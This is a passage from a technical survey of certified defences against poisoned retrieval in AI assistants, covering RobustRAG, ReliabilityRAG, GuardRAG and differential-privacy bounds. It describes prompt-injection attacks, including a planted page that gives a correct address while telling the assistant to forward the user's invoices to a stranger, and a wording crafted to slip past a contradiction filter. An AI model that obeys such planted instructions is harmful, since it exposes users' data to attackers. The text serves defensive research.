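A probability lies between 0 and 1, so $k'$ planted pages can add at most $k'$ to any token's sum. Let $A$ and $B$ be the highest and second-highest sums from the surviving honest pages alone. If the planted pages add $x$ to the leading token and $y$ to the runner-up, the lead becomes $A - B + x - y$, which lies between $A - B - k'$ and $A - B + k'$. This gives four cases.

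| Lead among the honest pages | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| $A - B > \eta + k'$ | The leading token only |
| $\lvert \eta - k' \rvert < A - B \le \eta + k'$ | The leading token or the no-retrieval token |
| $0 < A - B \le \eta - k'$ | The no-retrieval token only |
| Any other lead | Any token, so certification fails |

Certification fails when the attacker can raise another token more than $\eta$ above the honest leader, which is possible only if $\eta$ is smaller than $k'$. With $\eta = 0$, the honest lead must exceed $k'$ at every step, or the whole answer loses its certificate.

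The certification program starts with an empty answer and follows every possible next token. Where two tokens are possible, it branches, forming a tree in which each complete path is one answer. The program scores every answer and records the lowest score.

In the workshop question, with nine honest pages, one planted page and $\eta = 1$, a lead above 2 fixes the next token, and a smaller lead splits the tree. If each word is one token, and "Mill" gets a sum of 6.1 at the first step while "Harbour" gets 1.2, the lead is 4.9 and the answer must begin with "Mill". At the second step, "Lane" gets 7.5 and "Road" gets 0.4, so "Lane" is also fixed. At the third step, a comma gets 3.9 and the end-of-answer marker gets 2.6. That lead is only 1.3, so the attacker can choose between the comma and the no-retrieval token.

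Suppose the model would end the answer there if it had no pages. One branch then stops at "Mill Lane". If every later lead on the other branch is above 2, that branch has only one possible ending, such as "Mill Lane, behind the old bakery". Both replies contain the right address, so the program can certify the answer. The attacker can control only whether the assistant mentions the bakery.

Trees for long texts can contain more than a thousand replies. For some biographies, Xiang and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen replies and recorded the worst score. This score estimates the worst case but doesn't certify it, because an unscored reply could be worse.

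### What the experiments certified

For free text, Xiang and colleagues kept the set-up of their multiple-choice test, with ten Google results per question and one planted page. They used 50 biographies, 100 short-answer questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, and 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023.

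Free text was much harder to certify than multiple choice, where the ordinary vote had reached 69% to 71%. The table gives results for the two open models. Question-answering figures are percentages of correct answers. Biography figures are scores out of 100 from GPT-3.5, which compared each biography with one GPT-4 wrote from the person's Wikipedia article. The decoding results for biographies use $\eta = 4$.

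| Task and model | No pages | Ten pages, no defence | Keyword: no attack | Keyword: certified | Decoding: no attack | Decoding: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral | 8 | 69 | 71 | 38 | 62 | 37 |
| RealtimeQA, Llama-2 | 2 | 61 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 30 | 61 | 61 | 26 | 62 | 29 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2 | 10 | 57 | 56 | 31 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, Mistral | 59.4 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
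| Biographies, Llama-2 | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

With no attacker, the defence lowered scores on short answers only slightly, by at most seven points (Mistral with decoding on RealtimeQA). Biography scores fell by about 9 to 15 points. Setting $\eta = 1$ recovered part of this loss and brought Llama-2 to 70.6, close to its undefended 71.8, but the certified score for that setting (38.8) was estimated from sampled replies.

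Planted pages can't affect a model that reads no pages, so its scores in the no-pages column are automatically certified and provide a baseline for judging RobustRAG's certificates. The baseline is low for news questions, because the models can answer almost none of them from memory. But Mistral answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly from memory, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG could certify. On biographies it scored 59.4 from memory, against a certified 51.2. In those cases, someone who cared only about the guarantee would do better to turn off the search. The pages still help when nobody attacks, and Llama-2's certified scores are far above its scores without pages.

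These figures also depend on the settings. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Xiang and colleagues reported 47% certified accuracy for Mistral with keyword aggregation on Natural Questions, but only 54% accuracy without an attack. The later settings gave 26% certified accuracy and 61% without an attack. A higher keyword threshold removes more planted words but also more useful ones. In one test, raising it reduced accuracy without an attack from 59% to 52%.

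GPT-3.5 with keyword aggregation had similar certified accuracy on short answers, at about 37% to 38%, but its accuracy without an attack dropped more, from 65.4% to 56.4% on RealtimeQA. GPT-3.5 doesn't always return the same output for the same input, so its results are averages over five runs. The proof requires identical outputs for identical inputs, so the GPT-3.5 figures are not strictly certificates.

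### More corrupt pages, larger groups and edited pages

Certified accuracy falls as the corruption budget grows. On multiple choice, it stayed above 50% when three of the ten retrieved pages were planted but fell to zero with five. Retrieving more pages raised both certified accuracy and accuracy without an attack, although the gains shrank beyond ten pages because lower-ranked pages add less new information.

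Reading pages in groups has the same trade-off here as in the simple vote. Groups of three eliminated Mistral's seven-point loss on RealtimeQA, but certified accuracy fell as the groups grew.

Letting an attacker rewrite one page instead of planting one reduced Mistral's certified accuracy from 71% to 59% on multiple choice. On RealtimeQA, it fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with decoding. The largest drop was on Natural Questions with decoding, from 29% to 13%.

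### Why measured accuracy is higher than certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues also ran two attacks on the system. The first planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer whenever someone asked the question. The second planted false text, written by GPT-4, supporting a wrong answer. For the question-answering tests, they repeated the malicious text ten times within the planted page. Without a defence, the planted instruction succeeded on 66% of RealtimeQA questions with Mistral and 97% with Llama-2. With RobustRAG, neither attack succeeded more than 15% of the time on any dataset or model.

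Mistral with keyword aggregation answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under each of two attacks. Only 38% of the questions had a certificate, which covers any page that anyone could write. Neither attack was designed to exploit the keywords closest to the threshold, so a more careful attacker might push accuracy below 72%.

The certificate is also conservative, because it assumes that the attacker's planted page can make the model write any words at all, or give any probabilities at every decoding step. A real model might be harder to control. A question also counts as uncertified if there are too many possible replies to check, even if all of them would have been correct. Accuracy on these questions under the best possible attack is therefore at least 38% and probably no more than about 72%, but the experiments don't show where in that range it lies.

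### Running time

On a single A100 GPU, Xiang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.16 to 3.65 times. Decoding aggregation on short answers had the smallest slowdown, taking 0.51 seconds per question against 0.44 seconds with no defence. Keyword aggregation with four worked examples in the prompt had the largest, because the software repeats the examples in every call. A biography took 7.7 seconds with no defence, 9.6 seconds with decoding aggregation and 14.9 seconds with keyword aggregation.

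Other teams found RobustRAG slower. Quan and colleagues measured 3.15 seconds per question on Natural Questions, more than six times the 0.49 seconds without a defence. In tests by Tan and colleagues, keyword aggregation took about 26 to 27 seconds per question. The three teams used different hardware and software, so the times are hard to compare directly, but the small slowdowns in the original experiments may not hold in other set-ups.

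Decoding aggregation also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5, because the service would have required a new call for each token and each page.

### Reruns on later models

The models in the original experiments are now far behind the best available, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Quan and colleagues reran RobustRAG on Mistral-7B and two newer small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with ten documents, one of them poisoned. Without an attack, accuracy on Natural Questions was 63% to 67% with the defense and 69% to 78% without it. On MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, Llama lost seven points with the defense, Qwen lost one and Mistral gained five.

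RobustRAG did much worse on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from more than one document. Without an attack, its accuracy was 55% to 57%, compared with 71% to 76% without the defense. Attacks succeeded 19% to 40% of the time, compared with at most 18% on the other two datasets. Accuracy fell because RobustRAG reads each document separately, and no single document contains the whole answer. This may also explain why more attacks succeeded. If most benign documents lead the model to answer "I don't know", few answers remain, so the keyword threshold falls and one planted document can be enough to meet it. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one document can answer, and suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones.

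The effect on accuracy also varies between models. Tan and colleagues tested keyword aggregation on Natural Questions with eight documents. Without an attack, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for Mistral but fell from 67% to 48% for Vicuna-7B, another model from 2023. Long text remained a weakness on a somewhat stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. When Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) compared RobustRAG with their own system in *ReliabilityRAG*, GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 61.2 with keyword aggregation and 81 with no defense.

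All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the reruns measured accuracy and attack success without computing certificates. Certified accuracy might well be higher with a current model. A better model would find the right answer on more of the pages that contain it, though not on pages that lack it. This would raise the counts from unpoisoned pages and make the result harder for an attacker to change.

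### Certification as an offline test

As with the vote, certification starts from clean search results, which a deployed assistant doesn't have. It also requires a reference answer, here the correct address, which is what the assistant is trying to find. Certification can also take thousands of model calls per question. Researchers therefore run it in advance on test questions, and the deployed assistant runs only the answering procedure.

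Certified accuracy describes the system as a whole. If it is 38%, a user can't tell from that figure whether their question is among the 38%. The figure applies to new questions only if they resemble the test set and their search results agree with one another about as often as the test set's do.

A live system could run a more limited check that needs no reference answer. It could list every reply that would be possible if any $k'$ of the retrieved pages were replaced. If all of these replies gave the same address, then no attacker within the budget had changed it. This check has to allow for any page being replaced, so the certified accuracies for rewritten pages, such as 28% instead of 38% on RealtimeQA, are the better guide to how often it might succeed.

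## Keeping only documents that agree with one another

RobustRAG reduces each page to keywords or token probabilities before combining them, which makes its long answers worse. ReliabilityRAG, built by Shen and colleagues, also has the model answer from each page alone, but uses those answers only to select pages. The model then reads the full text of the selected pages together. This keeps far more information, but if a planted page is selected, its entire text reaches the final prompt. The guarantee is therefore a probability that no planted page is selected.

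### How ReliabilityRAG selects pages

1. The model answers the question from each page separately. The software drops any page that yields "I don't know".
2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers. It is a natural language inference model, which developers train to judge whether two statements contradict each other, whether one implies the other, or neither. A pair counts as contradictory if the model gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5.
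3. The software builds a graph with one point per page and a line between any two pages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest group of pages with no line between any of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
5. If several groups tie, it compares their highest-ranked pages, then their second-highest, and so on, and takes the group that ranks better at the first difference.
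6. The model answers the question again from the pages in that group.

Suppose six pages each yield an answer about where the plumber's workshop is. Pages 1, 3 and 4 give Mill Lane in different wordings, pages 2 and 6 give Harbour Road, and page 5 gives only a location near the bridge. The wordings of Mill Lane don't contradict one another, so they no longer split the vote. Page 5 doesn't contradict any other page, so the largest group without a contradiction is pages 1, 3, 4 and 5. Without page 4, the groups {1, 3, 5} and {2, 5, 6} would tie, and the first would win because page 1 outranks page 2.

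Finding the largest group of agreeing pages takes exponential time in general, but 20 pages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. With ten pages and Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because the model had to generate separate answers.

### What the theorem requires

The proof is short if the contradiction model never errs, honest pages never contradict one another, and every planted page contradicts every honest one. The $k - k'$ honest pages then form a group without contradictions. Any such group that contains a planted page must exclude every honest page, so it has at most $k'$ members. If fewer than half the pages are planted, the largest group is therefore the set of honest pages, and the system gives the same answer it would have given without the planted pages.

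The main theorem allows errors. Let $m = k - k'$ be the number of honest pages, $\epsilon_1$ the chance that the contradiction model reports a false conflict between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance that it misses a conflict between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires $k' \le k/5$ and

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+t)\,e\,m},$$

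where $e \approx 2.718$, $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and ½, and $t$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. The chance that the largest group contains a planted page then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, once $k$ is large enough.

The first condition limits false conflicts, so at least $(1-\mu)m$ honest pages form a group free of contradictions. A planted page can join a group of that size only if the contradiction model misses its conflict with every honest page in the group. With eight honest pages and $\mu = 0.25$, the group has at least six members, so a lone planted page needs five honest pages to form a group that large. If each conflict has a 20% chance of being missed, independently of the others, the model misses all five conflicts for a given set of five honest pages with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

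### The conditions for ten documents

When two of ten documents are planted, changing $\mu$ reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The last column uses $t$ close to 0, the most lenient setting. Setting $t$ close to 1 would halve the values in that column.

| $\mu$ | False conflicts must stay below | Missed conflicts must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 30.4% |
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 28.5% |
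| 0.25 | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| Just under 0.5 | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues use scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a test of examples chosen to fool such models. If every mistake counted, its 9% error rate on ordinary text would exceed the limit on false conflicts in every row. Its 30% error rate on hard text would fit only the first row, which allows almost no false conflicts.

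That comparison may be too harsh. The tests have three labels, and a model that confuses "implies" with "neither" is marked wrong even though that error doesn't matter here. Short answers to one question may also be easier to compare than the test sentences. So the accuracies don't establish either error rate, but they give no reason to think the conditions hold.

Ten documents are also too few for the theorem, whose proof needs about 15 when $\mu = 0.25$. One of the proof's two steps bounds the chance of failure by $e^{-\mu(m-1)/6}$, which is 75% for eight honest documents and 54% for sixteen. The bound falls to 4% for 80, but false conflicts must then stay below 0.3%. Retrieving more pages therefore strengthens the guarantee only if the contradiction model is also more accurate.

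Shen and colleagues therefore simulated small cases, drawing 5,000 random graphs for each setting. With 5% false conflicts and 20% or 40% missed conflicts, planted pages almost never entered a largest group until about three of ten pages, or seven of twenty, were planted. These results are much more encouraging than the theorem's numbers.

But both the proof and the simulation assume that errors on different pairs are independent, and an attacker can make them dependent. If the contradiction model misses the conflict between a planted answer and "Mill Lane" on one page, it will probably miss it on the next page that gives "Mill Lane". If the honest answers were identical, the model would miss either all five conflicts or none, so the probability of missing all five would be 20% instead of 0.03%.

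An attacker can also search for the wording that the contradiction model handles worst. The relevant $\epsilon_2$ is then the model's error rate on that wording, which a benchmark can't measure. A simple vote doesn't depend on such an error rate.

### Sampling pairs of pages by rank

For larger retrievals, Shen and colleagues adapt sample-and-aggregate, a method from privacy research. Each page gets a weight that reflects its reliability, and the weights sum to one. The software draws 20 small sets of pages, picking each page with a probability equal to its weight, and the model answers once per set. The contradiction test and the search for the largest group then run on the 20 sets instead of single pages.

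In the experiments, each set was a pair of pages drawn from 50, and each page had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The top page therefore had about 10% of the total weight, slightly more than the lowest 28 pages combined, so an attacker who takes first place gains more influence than one who fills the bottom half of the results.

If planted pages hold 10% of the weight, a pair is clean with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The chance that fewer than half of 20 pairs are clean is at most $e^{-2 \cdot 20 \cdot (0.81 - 0.5)^2}$, or 2.1%, so Shen and colleagues give this as an example of a 97.9% guarantee. But a clean majority is enough only if the contradiction model is perfect. The theorem for an imperfect model requires at least 80% of the sets to be clean. Because 0.81 barely exceeds 0.80, reaching the same confidence would take about 19,000 pairs by the same formula.

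### Accuracy with one planted page

Shen and colleagues tested the system by replacing one page with an instruction, repeated up to ten times, to give a particular wrong answer. Each cell below shows the score with no attack, with the first of ten pages attacked, and with the last attacked. Question-answering scores are percentages of correct answers, and biography scores are out of 100. The RobustRAG scores are for its keyword method.

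| Model and system | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 64 / 49 / 12 | 56 / 40 / 14 | 73 / 66 / 12 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56 / 53 / 55 | 46 / 44 / 44 | 59 / 57 / 57 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 / 68 / 60 | 60 / 55 / 58 | 74 / 70 / 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 77 / 49 / 64 | 67 / 31 / 41 | 81 / 66 / 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71 / 68 / 70 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 61 / 60 / 61 |
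| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66 / 60 / 65 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

ReliabilityRAG matched or beat RobustRAG in every cell and cost almost nothing when there was no attack. Its advantage was largest on biographies.

The sampling version did worse when the attack was on the first page. With Mistral-7B and 50 pages, it answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with no attack or with the last page attacked, but 54% with the first page attacked. On the biography task with the first page attacked, it scored 57.5, compared with 59.4 for RobustRAG and 67.9 for the undefended system.

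One experiment casts doubt on how much of the protection comes from detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues flipped each result of the contradiction test with a set probability. At 50%, the results carry no information about the pages, yet Mistral-7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with the last page attacked. It scored 60% with the unaltered test and 12% with no defence. When the results are random, the largest group of pages marked as consistent is small, so it often excludes the planted page by chance.

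### Several planted pages

Before testing attacks on several pages, Shen and colleagues replaced pages that didn't contain the right answer verbatim with reworded copies of pages that did, because on average only 26% of the pages for a RealtimeQA question contained it. They then attacked the lowest-ranked pages. With four of ten pages attacked, Mistral-7B answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. The sampling version's performance also declined more slowly than RobustRAG's in tests with up to 20 of 50 pages attacked.

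The cleaning matters because the theorem applies only to relevant pages and requires at least four honest ones for every planted one. If 26% of ordinary search results contain the answer, ten results include two or three honest relevant pages, so a single planted page would exceed the limit of one fifth.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both systems on pools of ten documents without this cleaning. With three false documents and GPT-4o, attacks on ReliabilityRAG succeeded on 14% to 20% of questions, depending on the dataset. With five, they succeeded on 37% to 46%. On two of the three datasets, these attacks succeeded more often with ReliabilityRAG (46% and 40%) than with no defence (30% and 23%). This doesn't contradict the proof, because five of ten is outside the theorem's limit. But once false documents form the largest group, the selection step removes the genuine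 ones and leaves the model with only the attacker's version.

Unlike defences that keep documents because they agree, GuardRAG treats close agreement as a warning sign. It groups documents by the similarity of their embeddings and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. Groups are more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and close to the question. With five false documents and GPT-4o, attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. GuardRAG has no formal guarantee, and honest documents can also agree. Adding reworded copies of correct passages, with no attack, reduced accuracy from 90% to 72%.

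### An injected instruction that contradicts nothing

Shen and colleagues justify the contradiction test by arguing that an attacker who wants a particular output must depart from what the honest pages support. This argument is reasonable when the output is an answer, but it fails when the attacker wants the agent to take an action and doesn't care about the answer.

Suppose a planted page gives the correct address, 14 Mill Lane, and also tells the assistant to forward the user's latest invoices to a stranger. The model's answer from that page is "14 Mill Lane", which contradicts no honest answer. The graph therefore has no line to the planted page, and every largest group includes it, because any group without it could grow by adding it. The system always keeps the page, whatever its rank and however many honest pages there are. If the final call has access to an email tool, the model can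 read the instruction and follow it.

The theorem's chance of a missed conflict is 1 here, so a single planted page is enough to make its conditions fail. The separate calls in the first step would also need to run without tools, or the agent could send the invoices out before the contradiction test begins.

A page can also lead the model to one answer when read alone and to another when read alongside other pages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't model such pages. They argue that the attack is less practical because a harmful final output must still diverge from honest sources. But the filter compares only the answers the model produces from each page in isolation, so it can't detect that divergence.

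One of the tested attacks was aimed at the filter. The planted page makes the model answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false, and the contradiction model rarely flags this answer. With the planted page ranked first of 50, the sampling version kept it for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually chose A. The attacker had to weaken the false answer to get it past the filter. An attacker who wants the agent to take a hidden side action wouldn't have to, because the visible answer can be entirely correct. None of these tests injected an instruction to take such an action.

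### Guarantees about meaning, encoders and search

Three other methods prove something about documents before the model writes its answer, and each proof depends on how some model represents text.

**PRA-RAG.** Tan and colleagues' system computes an embedding for every subset of three texts and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these embeddings. It takes the subset at the centre and gives the model a weighted average of its three texts' embeddings. Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around the original centre still contains a majority of the subset embeddings after any allowed corruption. The smallest majority ball after the attack then has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls must share at least one subset because each contains a majority, so an attacker can move the centre by at most $2R$. The software only approximates the centre, which raises the certified limit to $3R$.

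Distances here are angles between embeddings, and two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero. For Mistral-7B with one poisoned text among eight, the average certified limits under attack ran from 1.21 to 1.55 radians, or 69 to 89 degrees. For Vicuna-7B they ran from 99 to 134 degrees. These limits allow the combined text to lose nearly all resemblance to the original. Measured attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on these two models, but that result doesn't follow from the theorem.

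The limit on the angle assumes only that most subsets are clean. To conclude that the chosen subset is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume that every subset containing a poisoned text lies outside the clean cluster. They intend the method to defend against false texts and explicitly exclude prompt injection.

Quan and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, their system **RAGSentinel** gives the model only honest documents, which is closer to what a user wants. The system feeds the question to a separate encoder, first alone and then with each document, and records how far each document shifts the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, finds a robust centre of what remains, drops documents whose shifts are far from that centre, and passes at most half the documents to the model. The theorem requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned,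 that the honest ones lie close together, and that the poisoned ones lie far enough from them.

The "far enough" condition is demanding. Subtracting the average makes the shifts sum to zero, so the honest documents' shifts can be far from zero only if the poisoned documents' shifts are large in the opposite direction. With one poisoned document among ten, the theorem's conditions require that document to lie more than 12.5 times as far from the honest average as the two most different honest documents lie from each other. An operator can't check this on a live question without knowing which documents are poisoned.

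In tests with one poisoned document among ten, attacks succeeded between 3% and 11% of the time. With four poisoned documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Honest documents were still in the majority, so the distance condition must have failed. The threat model covers attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, and the tests include injected instructions that ask for one. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't query the encoder, an assumption that voting doesn't need.

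**RAGPart**, the method by Pathmanathan and colleagues that searches over combinations of document fragments, embeds each fragment separately and averages the embeddings within each combination. Its robustness proof is based on counting the harmful combinations. With five fragments, two of them poisoned, there are ten combinations of three, and nine contain at least one poisoned fragment. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging neutralises a lone poisoned fragment, so only the three combinations containing both are harmful. Because three of ten is a minority, the condition for robustness holds, but it fails without that assumption.

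The proof assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of fragments within a document, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes the whole document. RAGMask, a companion method with no such proof, hides stretches of a document one at a time and deletes any stretch whose removal sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. Both methods target text that someone has added to make an irrelevant document rank highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues give "The capital of France is Berlin" as a document that neither method can stop, because it is relevant to the question. A planted page about the plumber's address would pass for the same reason, whether it contained a false address or a hidden instruction.

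## Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Counting the votes proves that an attacker with two pages could not change the result when the plumber's account wins by 8 votes to 2, but it gives no guarantee at 6 to 5, because one page could reverse the result. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee that holds for every set of pages: replacing one page can multiply the probability of any action by at most a fixed factor. This requires the software to add random noise to its decisions, so it sometimes makes mistakes that an exact count would not.

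### Why a secrecy guarantee limits influence

The method comes from statistics. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of a paper from about a decade earlier, describes a trusted server that holds sensitive records. The server computes the true answer to a question, adds random noise and returns the sum. The noise is large enough that the returned answer reveals little about any one record.

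For an AI agent, the records are documents. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that reads documents and produces an action. It is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for all sets of documents $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document, and for every set $S$ of possible actions,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D) \in S],$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the documents have no effect at all. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ one document can multiply a probability by about 1.1, and at $\epsilon = 1$ by about 2.7.

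Differential privacy limits how much an action reveals about a document, and therefore also how much the document can influence the action. Suppose one page could raise the chance of a payment to the wrong account from 1% to 90%. Anyone who saw that payment could infer that the page was probably among the search results. If the action reveals almost nothing about which version of a page the assistant read, an attacker who chooses the version has almost no influence over the action.

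The inequality also limits how far an attacker can reduce the chance of the right action. Suppose the assistant pays the right account 99% of the time and does something else 1% of the time. At $\epsilon = 1$, one document can raise that 1% to at most 2.7%, so the assistant still pays the right account at least 97.3% of the time.

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) proves that the bound still holds after any later processing that doesn't use the documents again. A program can therefore pass an account number chosen with differential privacy to the payment tool without weakening the guarantee. If the model rereads the documents to fill in the amount, that step needs its own guarantee.

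### Several documents and several outputs

Replacing one document multiplies the probability of an action by at most $e^\epsilon$, so an attacker who replaces $k'$ documents can multiply it by at most $e^{k'\epsilon}$. This rule is known as group privacy. The table shows the highest possible probability of a harmful action that has a 1 in 10,000 chance on clean documents.

| $\epsilon$ | One corrupt document | Two | Five |
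|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4% | No useful limit |
| 8 | 30% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 16 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At $\epsilon = 16$ the factor is about 8.9 million, which puts the upper bound on the probability at 889. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound doesn't limit this action at all. The same is true for this action whenever $k'\epsilon$ is above about 9.2.

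The bound also weakens when the same documents affect several outputs. If the software makes $T$ decisions, each $\epsilon$-differentially private with its own noise, then by basic composition the decisions together are $T\epsilon$-differentially private. Under more advanced composition theorems, which allow a small extra chance of failure, the total $\epsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of $T$.

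The total $\epsilon$ can depend heavily on how it is calculated. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) considers 1,000 noisy votes with $\epsilon = 0.1$ each. Basic composition gives a total of 100, and an advanced rule gives about 26. The paper's own analysis, which adds less to the total for votes where one option is far ahead, gave 8.19 for a classifier of house-number photographs.

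Free text is hard to protect this way because each token is another decision, and the bounds for all the tokens add up. Yang and Zhu's *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) gives a bound of $\epsilon \le 2\Delta/\tau$ per token. Here $\Delta$ is the most that replacing one record can change the model's score for any token, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which makes word choice more random as it rises. If $\Delta$ and $\tau$ are both 1, a 100-token reply has a total bound of 200, which is useless as a limit on influence. Ordinary language models also don't guarantee a small $\Delta$. DP-Fusion instead enforces a limit by blending the model's predictions with and without the sensitive text. The mechanisms below avoid the problem by adding noise to one choice, such as an account number, or to a short list of keywords.

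### The probability that δ leaves unprotected

Some mechanisms satisfy only a weaker inequality, with a constant $\delta$ added:

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta.$$

This bound never falls below $\delta$, however small $\epsilon$ is. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000, and the assistant would make a certain harmful payment once in a million runs. One document could raise that probability to about 1.03 in 10,000, with almost all of the increase coming from $\delta$. Even if the assistant would never make the payment on clean documents, the probability could rise to 1 in 10,000.

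Vadhan interprets $\delta$ as an upper limit on the chance of catastrophic failure. Suppose an assistant ignores its ten pages in all but one of every 1,000 runs, when it picks a page at random and follows that page's instructions. Each page then controls the assistant in one of every 10,000 runs on average, so the assistant satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$. Privacy researchers try to make $\delta$ negligible for this reason, and it should also be negligible for an agent that strangers can attack thousands of times.

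The extra term also grows with the number of corrupt documents. For $k'$ documents it becomes

$$\delta\left(1 + e^{\epsilon} + \dots + e^{(k'-1)\epsilon}\right).$$

With five corrupt documents and the same settings, this comes to about 0.9%. The ceiling for the harmful action in the table rises from 1.5% to 2.3%.

### Adding noise to a vote

Papernot and colleagues developed their noisy vote to protect training data such as medical records. They split the data into parts that don't overlap and train a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label for a new example, the software adds noise to the vote counts, and only the winning label goes on to train a "student" model. For the assistant, each retrieved page takes the place of one teacher.

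The noise comes from a Laplace distribution. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and large values are exponentially rarer than small ones. The distribution's scale, $b$, is the average size of the noise. Replacing one page can move a vote from one account to another, which changes two counts by one each. Each change alters the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$, so the noisy vote has $\epsilon = 2/b$, which is 1 when $b = 2$.

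If two accounts are $m$ votes apart, the trailing account wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(2 + \frac{m}{b}\right)e^{-m/b}.$$

For the 8–2 vote and a scale of 2, this error rate is 6.2%, whereas an exact vote always picks the right account. The next table shows the effect of an attacker replacing pages that support the right account with pages that support the wrong one. The last column applies the general inequality to the clean error rate of 6.2%.

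| Pages replaced | Votes, right–wrong | Exact vote picks wrong account | Noisy vote picks wrong account | Highest rate the privacy bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8–2 | Never | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 7–3 | Never | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 6–4 | Never | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 5–5 | Depends on the tie rule | 50% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 4–6 | Always | 72.4% | 98.3% |

The exact vote is better than the noisy vote in every row up to and including two replaced pages, the most its certificate covers. With two pages replaced, the noisy vote errs more than a quarter of the time.

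In return, the noise bounds one page's influence however close the vote is. Suppose eleven pages split 6–5 for the right account. Replacing one page can switch an exact vote from always right to always wrong. With noise of scale 2, the same replacement raises the chance of choosing the wrong account from 38% to 62%. Papernot and colleagues add noise because a plain count can depend on a single voter. But even without an attack, a 38% error rate is too high for a user who wants the bill paid correctly.

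The noise causes errors even when the pages agree. At $\epsilon = 1$, a unanimous 10–0 vote still picks the other account 1.2% of the time. Getting the error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes a lead of 21 votes, so ten pages could not produce the clean probability assumed in the first table.

A smaller $\epsilon$ can therefore make the assistant less safe. Reducing the noise scale to 0.5 raises $\epsilon$ to 4, and one page can then multiply a probability by 55. But the clean error rate for the 8–2 vote falls to about 1 in 46,000, so the error rate with one page replaced is at most 0.12%, compared with a bound of 16.9% at $\epsilon = 1$. For the 6–5 vote, less noise helps the attacker, because one page now raises the chance of the wrong account from 14% to 86%. Less noise improves safety when the documents clearly agree, which is also when an exact vote can give a certificate.

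### Splitting documents into groups

Noisy voting is one case of sample-and-aggregate, a method that Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2007). The method divides the data into non-overlapping groups, runs the same computation on each, and combines the results with noise. Each record belongs to only one group, so it can affect only that group's result. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), a follow-up to the teacher-voting system, explains the system's privacy in the same way, by noting that each training example could have influenced only one teacher.

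As with an exact vote, the proof holds no matter what computation runs inside each group. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta) uses this property to build private classifiers from any ordinary learning method.

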